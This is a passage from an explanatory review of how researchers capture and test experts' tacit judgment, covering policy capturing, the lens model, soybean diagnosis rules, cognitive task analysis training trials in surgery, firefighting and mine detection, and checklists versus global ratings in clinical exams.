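| Running to catch a ball | A theory that would not work | A record of the catcher's movement, the ball and the angle of gaze | How the catcher moves the hands |
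| Finding keys while typing | The places of 15 letters out of 26 | A record of keystrokes | How the fingers move between keys |
| First impression of a mammogram | That it looks bad | Many labeled cases | A reason that a person could check |

A record of movement has to include what the person was responding to. A film of only a catcher's legs would show when the catcher sped up and slowed down, but no one could work out the rule the catcher was following without knowing where the ball was.

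Labeled cases take the most work to produce. Siviengphanom and colleagues needed more than 54,000 ratings across their set to get one reliable score for each mammogram, whereas Carlson circled 18 pictures. A later biopsy or diagnosis, where available, makes a better label than a radiologist's impression.

Analysing a skill can move it to a category that needs fewer labeled cases. Before Biederman and Shiffrar's study, the professionals they met had learned to sex even the common types of chick from labeled cases alone, by sorting live birds and having an expert check them. A skill may therefore be in the "only many labeled cases" category because nobody has yet asked an expert to circle the right place, or because there is no such place, as the results from the opposite breast suggest for mammograms.

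Researchers could find out which category a new skill belongs to by improving on the chick experiment. For weld inspection, they could give one group of novices an inspector's verbal rule, another group photographs on which the inspector had circled the critical area, and a third group both. A fourth would get only photographs labeled "pass" or "fail". All four groups would then judge new welds whose quality the researchers had checked by cutting them open. If the third group did as well as the inspectors, a company would have little reason to pay for thousands of labels.

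## What experts say they weigh, compared with models of their decisions

When an inspector has graded hundreds of welds, a statistician with measurements of the same welds can use the grades to estimate how much weight the inspector gave to each cue, then compare the estimates with the inspector's own account. Psychologists call this policy capturing. They have used it since the 1960s to find out whether people know how they judge, though mostly with cues that somebody had already measured or written down.

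### Stated and fitted weights

Suppose an inspector grades 200 welds from 0 to 10. Somebody else has measured the gas holes in each weld, the depth of the groove along its edge and the unevenness of its width. The statistician finds the weights that best reproduce the grades:

grade = b₀ + b₁ × holes + b₂ × groove + b₃ × unevenness + error

This is a linear regression. If each cue is measured in standard deviations, the weights are comparable, so a b₁ of −0.6 and a b₂ of −0.3 mean that holes count twice as much as the groove, though the inspector might have said that they count equally. The formula summarizes the grades but may not describe how the inspector thinks. An inspector who looks for holes first, and checks the groove only if there are few holes, could produce grades that fit the same formula quite well.

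Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971. Three cues were usually enough to account for more than 80% of the variation in judgments that a model could predict. The judges overestimated the weight they gave to minor cues and underestimated how heavily they relied on a few major ones. If weld inspectors do the same, a rubric they write will have too many criteria and spread the points too evenly.

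But the fitted weights can be misleading too. In 1978, Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau studied livestock judges, who rate young female pigs for breeding. When the judges worked from written descriptions in which the traits varied independently, they used about nine to eleven traits. When they worked from photographs of real pigs, the analysis detected fewer than three. The judges were probably still using the other traits, but good traits tend to occur together in real pigs, so a statistician cannot easily separate their effects. If two cues correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the cues were unrelated. An expert may therefore use a cue all the time even though its fitted weight is small.

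Alternatively, people may know their weights but be bad at turning them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick out their own fitted weights from among those of others, and many could. They found more self-knowledge this way than earlier researchers had by asking for numbers.

Results for doctors were less encouraging. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from descriptions of their own and other doctors' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones fitted to their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognize a fitted policy might therefore also have failed to recognize the policy they stated.

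The same researchers then recorded which information 30 family doctors chose to look at before deciding on a prescription. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not of what affected their decisions. A doctor might check every patient's age and call it important, even though age hardly ever changes the prescription. This agrees with Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they attended to. It would also explain why judges overrate minor cues, since they look at them.

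The home-hunters in Morris and colleagues' study, who had every attribute labeled for them, described their own weights much better than this. Nobody has run an equally careful test on experts who have to find the cues by eye or touch. Researchers would first have to measure those cues, which is easy for the width of a weld but hard for the "look" of a baby.

People may form some of their stated rules only when asked for them. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, asked people with and without physics training to draw or choose the paths of moving objects. They proposed that people put a theory of motion together on the spot, whereas other psychologists had attributed common mistakes to a settled but wrong theory. Ranney (1994), in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, accepted that the answers varied with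 the context, but objected that Cooke and Breedin had defined the theories vaguely, combined the data too coarsely and used questions that couldn't tell one theory from another. Given this dispute, a simple check for interviewers is to ask about the same rule in several situations and see whether it changes.

### The lens model

Fitted weights show what an expert relies on, which is useful to copy only if the expert is right. In the lens model, which psychologists developed from the work of Egon Brunswik, a researcher fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the expert's judgments and the other predicts the truth, such as the strength of each weld when a machine pulls it apart. The expert's accuracy then splits into parts:

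r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for predicting it. It measures how predictable the task is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the best linear formula for predicting them. It measures how consistently the expert applies a linear rule.
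- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, so it is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors, meaning whatever each formula fails to predict.

C is the term to examine for tacit knowledge. If it is above zero, the expert tends to depart from their own formula in the right direction. They may be combining the cues in ways a weighted sum can't represent, or using a cue the researcher didn't measure. An unmeasured cue may still be easy to describe. For example, an inspector may have heard from the foreman which welder was tired.

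If an inspector's Re and Rs are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.3, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576, and the second is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.108. The inspector's judgments therefore have a correlation of 0.684 with the truth, and 0.108 of that comes from knowledge that any list of these cues and their weights would leave out.

The formula fitted to the inspector's own grades has a correlation with the truth of G × Re, or 0.72, which is higher than the inspector's. The formula loses the 0.108 but gains 0.144 because it applies the inspector's weights in the same way to every weld, whereas the inspector grades two identical welds differently depending on the light, the hour or the previous weld. At these values of G, Re and Rs, the inspector would need a C above 0.4 to beat the formula.

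The inspector's extra knowledge is still useful. The part of the grades that the formula can't predict correlates 0.18 with the truth (0.3 × 0.6). The best mixture of the formula and this remainder would weight them 4 to 1 and correlate 0.74 with the truth. The inspector's own grades weight them 4 to 3, so they contain useful knowledge but far too much noise. Having the inspector grade each weld several times, without knowing which ones are repeats, and averaging the grades should remove much of the noise and keep the knowledge.

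Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249, so its averages may differ slightly.) The last column gives the accuracy of the formula fitted to the judge:

| Tasks | r | G | Re | Rs | C | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
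| Judges were novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Judges were experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Cues given to the judge | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Judge had to work out the cues | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

On average, then, the formula is more accurate than the person whose judgments it models. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test needs new cases, because researchers fitted the formula's weights to the same cases they used for this comparison. With experts, the formula's advantage almost disappears. Their C is 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, as one would expect if experts know things that the researcher's list of cues leaves out.

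The experts had less predictable tasks, so their lower achievement does not mean that experience made them worse. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for task predictability and differences in C, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts.

For perceptual work, the last two rows of the table matter most. In most of these experiments, people were given the values of the cues, as if a doctor read the size and firmness of a lump on a form. A formula can easily do such a task. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to work out the values themselves achieved 0.62, compared with 0.46 for those who were given them. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that laboratory studies with ready-made cues underestimate people whose skill is in seeing or feeling.

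In 1972, Hillel Einhorn reported a case in which experts could perceive cues but not combine them. Pathologists examined slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rated several features of each slide before rating overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings predicted survival to some extent. A project that collected only the overall ratings would have lost the predictive information in the feature ratings.

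In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) argued that even formulas with random weights predict better than human judges, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. If an expert in an interview names the right cues and says whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, wrong weights may reduce accuracy only slightly, and the main difficulty is measuring the cues.

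Averages like these hide an important advantage people have over formulas, which is that they can act on rare facts the formula leaves out. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) describes what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cues. A formula might predict from someone's habits where they will go tonight, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg will ignore the prediction. A cue that turns up once in 500 cases barely changes C, even if missing it would be disastrous. Policy capturing can't recover such cues from ordinary records, but interviews about unusual incidents are well suited to finding them.

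### Stated rules against learned rules

Builders of expert systems found it so slow to get rules from specialists that they called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Webb and Wells, in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, described this bottleneck as one of the primary constraints on developing such systems. Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, noted that much of what an expert knows, even in a narrow field, is hard to express as rules.

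Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested a way around the bottleneck in 1980. They compared rules that a program had learned from diagnosed soybean plants with rules obtained by asking an expert. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe the system that grew out of this work, which was meant to advise growers on 17 diseases. For one set of rules, plant pathologists explained how they made a diagnosis, and the researchers wrote the explanations in a formal notation. For the other, a program received a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed and worked out its own rules. Both sets then diagnosed 340 cases:

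| | Pathologists' stated rules | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

With the rules the pathologists stated, the right disease was nearly always on the list but often not at the top. The pathologists had evidently named the relevant symptoms, but their rules weighed those symptoms wrongly against one another. Judges' stated weights tend to fail in the same way.

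The notation is partly to blame. In the stated rules, significant symptoms together contribute 80% of a disease's score and confirming symptoms 20%, percentages that the researchers assumed. Within each group, the program averages the symptoms. In one worked example, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. Powdery mildew, which grows there, scores 0.90. Downy mildew, which grows on the lower surface, still scores 0.79 because the surface is only one of seven significant items, so the program offers both diagnoses. A pathologist who said that downy mildew grows on the lower surface presumably meant that to count for more than one of seven equally weighted symptoms.

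The soybean program learned from pathologists' diagnoses and outperformed the method the pathologists described. Slatter cites this result as a sign that programs could already improve on human expertise in some simple tasks, but it doesn't show that the program outperformed the pathologists themselves.

Besides labelling the plants, the experts helped choose the features used to describe them. The research team, which included plant pathologists, described each case using 41 features, such as the month, the rainfall and whether leaf spots had yellow halos. They chose features that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could check without a microscope. They distinguished between a feature's values only where the difference might affect the diagnosis. Slatter says a specialist normally helps to choose the attributes and examples from which a program learns. Because the program learned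 from cases, the experts did not have to state their weights, but they still had to name the cues.

Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, relayed a note by Marion Edwards, who had later tried and failed to reproduce the published results for the stated rules. Edwards used a public copy of the data that differed from the original, so the failure doesn't discredit the experiment. But two of the stated rules also conflicted with the recorded cases. One required below-normal rainfall for a root disease, although all ten cases of it in the public copy had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the expert's rule required normal or higher rainfall and the learned rule normal or lower, and Edwards could not determine which was right. Such conflicts could come from an expert's mistake, a slip in writing down the rule or an error in the data, and the evidence here doesn't show which.

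The points on a rubric are stated weights, so they may differ from the weights experts actually use. To check, a company could have its experts give 100 pieces of work an overall grade, score the same pieces on each criterion, and fit the weights that best predict the overall grades. If a criterion worth 20 points has no visible effect on those grades, the company should ask the experts about it before using the rubric for training.

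### When a judgment is worth capturing

Anyone who uses an expert's stated rules, or a formula fitted to the expert's decisions, assumes that the expert's judgment is worth copying. Shanteau compared occupations in 1992 and found that experts tended to judge well when they dealt with things instead of human behavior, faced similar problems repeatedly, got feedback and could check their answers objectively. Livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors were among his examples of experts who judged well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly.

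Bolger lists similar obstacles. People can't become much better at a task if nobody could predict the outcome, if every problem is unique, if there is no objective standard, if information arrives too fast, or if they don't find out whether they were right. A life insurance underwriter, for example, may wait many years to learn whether a decision was sound. Bolger also cites a 1989 review of more than fifty comparisons in clinical psychology, which found that training improved accuracy but experience added virtually nothing, with graduate students judging as well as people with years of practice.

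In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had long studied the skilled judgment of fire commanders, published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn those regularities from good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

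By these standards, much physical work looks promising, because metal, clay and soil behave regularly and the worker often sees the result within minutes. But people may learn slowly from feedback alone. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the right answer after each case improved their judgment, in experiments that averaged about a hundred practice trials. Chick sexers learned very well with the same kind of feedback, but over hundreds of thousands of birds.

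Experts can also use cues poorly under good conditions. Soil judges classify the texture of a sample largely by its feel, and a laboratory can easily check their answers. Yet Gaeth and Shanteau found in 1984 that expert soil judges took account of materials irrelevant to the classification. Bolger suggests that these materials may matter in other tasks the judges often do, so the judges may have considered them out of habit or to rule something out. If so, an AI system trained on their classifications would learn the habit. Fitting a formula to the judges' classifications of samples of known composition would reveal it.

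Even in a suitable field, somebody has to choose the experts. Many researchers simply require ten years' experience. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces this rule to studies of composers and chess players and points out that ten years was an average. Some people become experts sooner, and others become competent and stay there. He lists five kinds of evidence:

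- a detailed career history, including hours spent on the task itself and not just in the job
- professional achievements or licenses
- measured performance on familiar tasks
- whom colleagues go to with a difficult problem
- the knowledge that the person displays in a cognitive task analysis

Hoffman recommends using at least two of the five, and ideally three. In a project to preserve knowledge at electric utilities, testing everyone would have taken too long, so managers picked the people everyone else consulted ("He's the turbine guy").

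That was a sensible choice under pressure, but the five kinds of evidence are not equally good. An astrologer could have a long career, professional honors, admiring colleagues and an elaborate body of knowledge. Only measured performance would reveal the astrologer's lack of skill. Weather services measure performance well because they score each forecaster on how much the forecasts improve on a guess from past climate records. Anyone hiring weld inspectors or grain graders to produce training data could test them similarly, on samples whose true condition is known.

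David Weiss and Shanteau proposed a weaker test for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The expert judges a set of items, some of them more than once, and the researcher divides the variation in judgments across different items by the variation across repeats of the same item. A high ratio means that the person distinguishes between items consistently. An expert who fails this test is probably not worth recording. Passing is much weaker evidence of expertise, since someone who graded pots by weight alone would get an excellent score.

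## Whether learners improve when taught from elicited knowledge

Another way to check an expert's account is to teach it to somebody. If interviews recover things that lectures and textbooks leave out, learners taught from the interviews should do better than learners who take the usual course. Researchers have run a few dozen trials of this kind, most of them small, and the learners taught from interviews generally did better, sometimes much better. But in some trials, researchers graded learners on the same list that their lessons came from, which makes the real benefit hard to judge.

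### The average benefit

Trials use different tests, so researchers compare them with the standardized mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

SMD = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose apprentices who learn from interview material average 75 points on a welding test, other apprentices average 70, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the 5-point gap divided by 10, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average apprentice in the first group scored higher than about 69% of the second group. By a common convention, an SMD above 0.8 is large.

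Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined 20 studies of CTA-based training in 2013 and found an average standardized mean difference of 0.871 across 56 comparisons. That would put the average CTA-trained learner ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. One of the 20 is the chick-sexing experiment, whose comparison group got no instruction at all, so it can't show that CTA is better than another way of preparing a lesson. Even where both groups were taught, a course that took months to design may beat an ordinary lecture for reasons unrelated to the interviews.

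Four of the comparisons used the critical decision method and averaged 0.329. Another 11 used PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation) and averaged 1.598. In PARI, which came out of US Air Force work on electronics troubleshooting, one expert sets a fault for another to find, and the second expert explains the reason for each action and what its result means. The two averages can't be compared reliably, because four comparisons are very few and the trainees were probably learning different kinds of work. The remaining 41 comparisons came from studies that did not report their method. The analysis is therefore fair evidence for CTA-based courses in general, but little help in choosing an interview method.

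The reported effects are larger still in surgery. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies with 327 participants. Surgical trainees who learned from CTA material scored 1.36 standard deviations higher than other trainees on tests of knowledge and 2.06 higher on technical performance. The difference in technical performance would put the average CTA-trained trainee ahead of 98% of the others, a larger effect than one would expect from a change in teaching material. Each estimate comes from only four trials, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.67 to 2.05 for knowledge and 1.17 to 2.96 for performance).

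Medical students did not clearly benefit from CTA-based training. In two trials, one on cricothyrotomy and one on keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, students who received it performed no better than other students. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical experience before they can use what experts tell them about decisions. That is plausible, but the researchers in the cricothyrotomy trial did not report how they did their CTA, so their training material may have been worse.

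*Using Cognitive Task Analysis to train Orthopaedic Surgeons* (Ahmad, Bhattacharyya and Gupte, 2020) describes two trials in which students improved. One used a multiple-choice test, and the other multiple-choice questions and finger swipes on a screen.

### A test made from the lesson

In one of the trials behind the surgical averages, Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two courses on cricothyrotomy, the emergency operation to open a blocked airway. Both courses had a lecture with slides, a demonstration on a model, and practice with feedback. The 12 people in the CTA group had slides and a script based on the interviews with six surgeons, and an extra aid to use while practising. Five surgeons who did not know which course anyone had taken then watched each person perform the operation on a model.

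The CTA group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a standardized mean difference of about 1.08 (standard 95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 1.9).

The marking scheme is a problem because the CTA group practised with something close to it. The researchers wrote the 19-point checklist from the surgeons' merged interviews, then wrote the slides, script and practice aid from the checklist. One of the surgeons they had interviewed taught the CTA group. The other group's teacher had not taken part in the interviews or seen any of the CTA material, and so did not know what was on the checklist.

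Students from two equally good courses could score differently on a test like this. Three of the 19 points are for preparing equipment: testing the cuff on the breathing tube, swapping a part inside the tube, and attaching a carbon dioxide monitor to the bag. If the ordinary course treats these as an assistant's job, its students would lose three points even if they opened the airway just as well, and three points is more than the difference between the groups. Campbell and colleagues report only total scores, so readers can't check whether this happened. The two groups did not differ significantly on a separate set of open-ended questions about what to do in a given case.

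(The CTA group also felt more confident, but the table of confidence ratings lists 31 people in a trial of 26.)

Some of the result still holds, because the assignment was random, the raters were blind to it, and six trauma surgeons agreed on the items on the list. The interviews evidently produced instructions that beginners could carry out on a model soon after hearing them. It is less clear whether the beginners learned to feel what a surgeon feels. When a student checks the membrane by touch, a rater can see where the fingers go but not whether the student can tell the membrane from the cartilage around it.

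Pooling trials doesn't remove this problem, since an average of inflated effects is also inflated. Trials with an independent test are better evidence. Ahmad and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop CTA training tools, ran one on knee arthroscopy (keyhole surgery of the knee) with 16 novice trainees. Raters used an established scale for arthroscopic skill, and the CTA group scored 19.5 while the comparison group scored 10.6, an SMD of about 2.9. But the comparison group got no extra material, so the trial mostly shows that extra study helps.

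A trial on hip replacement, also in their review, is more convincing because one of its outcomes, the angle of the artificial socket, can be measured without reference to the interviews. Its 36 surgical residents got either a CTA-based tool or a standard manual with a video. Those with the CTA tool were 35% faster, needed 92% fewer prompts and set the socket at a more accurate angle. The number of prompts may again depend on knowing the list.

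Hardly any of this research involves patients. Edwards and colleagues found only one study that reported patient outcomes, in which trainees inserted central venous catheters. The CTA group caused no complications and the other group caused two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gill, Ahmad and colleagues argue in *Cognitive task analysis (CTA) in orthopaedics* that CTA should become a standard part of surgical training, and cite a 2021 trial on repairing torn knee cartilage among the newer evidence. But they also say that the studies are small and that researchers have yet to explore properly whether the gains carry over to real operations.

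### Agreeing with a panel

ShadowBox is a way to teach from experts' reasons without the experts present. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City fire department, devised the original version in 2008, and Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, adapted it for the military. The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down the reasons for the ranking. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts noticed that the trainee missed. If the experts disagreed, the trainee may also see a minority view.

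Hintze tested this training on 29 newly promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the officers who had been seeing the panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, and the others scored 73.6. Hintze did not adjust for the two groups' initial agreement with the panel.

Klein and Borders ran a similar test with about 60 Marines, using scenarios about dealing with civilians abroad, such as one in which Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. By the fourth scenario, Marines who had seen the panel's answers picked its first choice 59% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had not. The SMD was 0.63, a respectable effect for three hours of training with a paper booklet. The measure is noisy because each scenario had only three or four decision points. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw the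 answers agreed with the panel less at the end than at the beginning.

This test is more circular than the earlier one, because the score measures only agreement with the panel. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and dropped five, all with long combat experience, because their answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, winning civilians' trust. There was some basis for this approach, which came from CTA interviews with 41 police and military personnel, including people whose colleagues thought they handled civilians especially well. Still, a Marine who had learned to think like the five dropped experts would have scored badly. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether closer agreement leads to better work in the field.

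Written scenarios are also a weak way to teach perception, because the writer does the noticing for the trainee, for example by describing a crowd as restless. Klein and Borders discuss a video version in which trainees click on whatever seems important, then compare the time, place and reason for each click with the experts'. Experts could then teach by pointing, which worked well for the common types of chick.

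### Finding mines

Mine detection can be scored by whether people find the buried mines, so a trial needs no panel or checklist. It is also a physical skill that depends on fine differences in sound. When the US Army tested its PSS-12 handheld metal detector in 1991, soldiers found nearly all the mines that contained plenty of metal, but only 3% of the dummies that stood in for the M14, a small plastic mine with very little metal.

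James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to learn how experienced operators did better. *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) reports that he first tested two of them to make sure they could find low-metal mines. According to Minkel's magazine account of the work, *Swept Up in Land Mines*, they were Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group, and a protégé of his. Staszewski filmed them searching for dud mines and recorded the position of the detector head, the detector's clicks, and what the men said as they thought aloud.

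Army instructions recommended sweeping the detector at three feet per second, but the experts moved it at about one foot per second, in overlapping sweeps. When they heard something, they moved the detector head around the spot to find where the signal started and stopped, and built a mental picture of its outline. Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues explain in *PETALS* that experts compare this outline with those they remember to judge whether they have found a mine or a piece of scrap, and whether there is one object or several. A small anti-personnel mine produces a small round outline, and an anti-vehicle mine produces a larger, roughly square one.

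Staszewski turned this into a model of the skill and used it to plan a course. *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) describes a test of the course on 20 combat engineers who had just finished the Army's standard training. Before the new course, they found 57% of the buried dummy mines overall and 16% of the M14s. Part of the group then had 12 to 15 hours of drill each, with immediate feedback, partly from a camera system that tracked how well they covered the ground. The researchers made the targets by putting small metal parts inside hockey pucks.

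Afterwards, the trained soldiers found 94% of the dummies, and their detection rate for M14s was more than six times that of the untrained group. The report also gives their overall rate as three times the untrained group's, but this is probably a mistake, because it would mean the untrained soldiers had fallen from about 57% to 31%. Eight of the trained soldiers later searched a gravel road for real mines with disabled firing mechanisms. They found 97% of them, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%.

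The untrained group apparently had no extra practice, so this experiment can't separate the experts' technique from 12 hours of drill. Results from Fort Polk in Louisiana help a little. In 2001, Army instructors there gave soldiers a class of 20 to 30 minutes and a few minutes' practice, and tested them before and after:

| Type of mine | Found with the old technique | Found with the new technique |
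|---|---|---|
| M14 (anti-personnel, hardly any metal) | 17% | 76% |
| PMA-3 (anti-personnel, little metal) | 35% | 87% |
| VS-2.2 (anti-tank, little metal) | 29% | 85% |
| M16 (anti-personnel, metal) | 72% | 94% |
| M15 (anti-tank, metal) | 75% | 94% |

These soldiers had very little practice, so most of the improvement must have come from something an instructor could explain quickly. But the study had no comparison group, and the soldiers walked the same lanes twice, so some may have remembered where the mines were.

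The officer who sent in the figures also mentioned that there had been no time to teach pattern recognition in much detail. Much of the gain may therefore have come from sweeping slowly and overlapping the sweeps, which can be explained in a sentence, and little from the mental outlines, the perceptual part of the skill. Staszewski's report gives no false-alarm rates, which would help settle this. A soldier who reported a mine at every click would find almost all the mines, but would also report every nail and bottle cap. Jayatilaka and colleagues note that one group of deminers in Cambodia removes about a hundred harmless pieces of metal for every mine.

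The outlines have proved harder to teach. The Army adopted Staszewski's course and a similar one for the next detector, which added ground-penetrating radar (Staszewski, *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value*). But in *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* (2006), Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues observed soldiers learning to use the newer detector and concluded that those who passed were not adequately skilled. The soldiers had learned little about using the radar and were not confident that they could tell mines from clutter. Schweitzer and colleagues recommended more hands-on time with the patterns that different objects produce, and quicker, more frequent feedback.

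Jayatilaka and colleagues tested one way to provide that feedback. They built a system that records and displays where a trainee moves the detector and where the trainee marks the edges of a signal. In the first version, trainees saw the display while they searched, and treated it as one more thing to attend to. In the final version, the instructor used it to correct them straight after each exercise. Two instructors taught the basic course to 59 civilians, about half of them with the system. In the final exam, which everyone took without the system, those who had trained with it made errors on 6% of the problems with several mines close together, and the others on 21%. Both groups had been taught the experts' technique, so trainees evidently needed someone to see what they were doing and correct their mistakes, as well as a good description of the technique.

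### What the learner brings

A gain among trainees doesn't prove that the text contains the skill, or that an AI system could learn the skill from it. The combat engineers already knew how to work the detector. They could hold it level over rough ground and hear when the signal changed, and an instruction to slow down and overlap the sweeps was enough to make them use those abilities better. The instruction doesn't describe how the arm should move or what a faint signal sounds like, because soldiers already know. A robot would have to learn this from another source. If Edwards and colleagues are right that students benefit less than surgical trainees because they have less experience to build on, a machine with no experience of handling tissue may benefit less still.

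Deminers struggle with the outlines partly because they have to remember every point where the signal changed, which a computer can do easily. Jayatilaka and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which novices who saw these points on a screen made accurate judgments, even when someone else had collected them. With a record of the detector's position and signal, part of what Rockwell pictured becomes a shape that other people can see and a program could learn to classify.

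Staszewski reports that by 2002 a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon had begun field tests of a robot that used the experts' technique, but does not give the number of mines it found. A trial for AI could follow the same plan as the trial with soldiers. Researchers would send two robots over lanes of buried mines and scrap, one with its ordinary program and one with the experts' instructions added, and count the mines found and the false alarms. Adding a third robot, with the same instructions but also trained on recordings of the experts' sweeps, would give some idea of how much the instructions had left out.

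## Checklists, overall ratings and paired comparison in judging human work

In most of those trials, markers scored the trainees' work, often with a checklist. Markers using the same checklist look for the same things, so they should give similar scores. But the scores are useful only if they match a good judge's opinion of the work, and experts often judge without a list. Researchers can instead ask for an overall rating, which is one grade for the whole performance, or show an expert two pieces of work and ask which is better.

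### Experienced doctors and their low scores

Medical schools test clinical skill with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations and do a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner ticks off what they ask and do. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians on two 15-minute interviews. Examiners gave the physicians the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

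A student who asks every textbook question gets a mark for each. An experienced doctor may recognize the problem early, ask only the questions that could change the diagnosis, and so lose marks. That is probably part of the explanation, but the physicians' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the students', so the overall ratings may have reflected something else, such as a confident manner.

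Later results were more favorable to checklists. When internal medicine residents in their first four years of training took a similar examination, there was only one station out of 27 where overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. These candidates were all still in training, however, so the result doesn't show how doctors with long experience would score.

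Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, reviewed 45 studies in which examiners used both kinds of form on simulated tasks, about half of them surgical. (A global rating scale often has several broad items, so it is slightly more structured than a single grade.) The average reliabilities were:

| | Checklist | Global rating scale |
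|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76. That is close to the expected maximum, since two forms with these rater reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.79 (√(0.81 × 0.78)) even if they measured the same thing. But an examiner who fills in both forms may let a general impression influence the checklist scores, which would raise the correlation.

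The same problem affects the 0.92. The items on a global scale may agree because they all reflect one skill, or because an examiner who liked the performance marked everything up. The reliability between stations is better evidence for global ratings, at least where each station has its own examiner. It suggests that a good global rating on one task is a better sign that the candidate will do well on the next than a good checklist score is.

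### What a checklist is good for

Checklists are most useful when the rater is not an expert. Ilgen and colleagues point out that raters using a checklist mark whether the candidate did or omitted something observable, which helps raters who don't know the task and gives them specific feedback for the candidate. A surgeon who operates very well but forgets to count the swabs may still get a high overall rating, whereas a checklist with an item for swabs will record the omission. However, every task needs its own checklist, while one global scale can serve for many.

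These advantages shrink when an item requires judgment. Eight raters marked videos of 22 residents who had taken an emergency care course, and their reliability was only 0.30 on whether the residents did things correctly and 0.39 on whether they did them in time. An item like "Inserts the needle correctly" takes an expert to mark, even though it looks simple enough for a novice.

Examiners outside medicine face the same choice. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (2017) compares checklists and global scales for work that combines several skills. Using both can also reveal problems with the assessment itself. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, used gaps between the two to find faulty stations. Similarly, if a welding school's inspectors dislike many of the welds that pass its checklist,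 the list probably lacks a criterion, or the inspectors are objecting to something that doesn't matter.

### Judging moles

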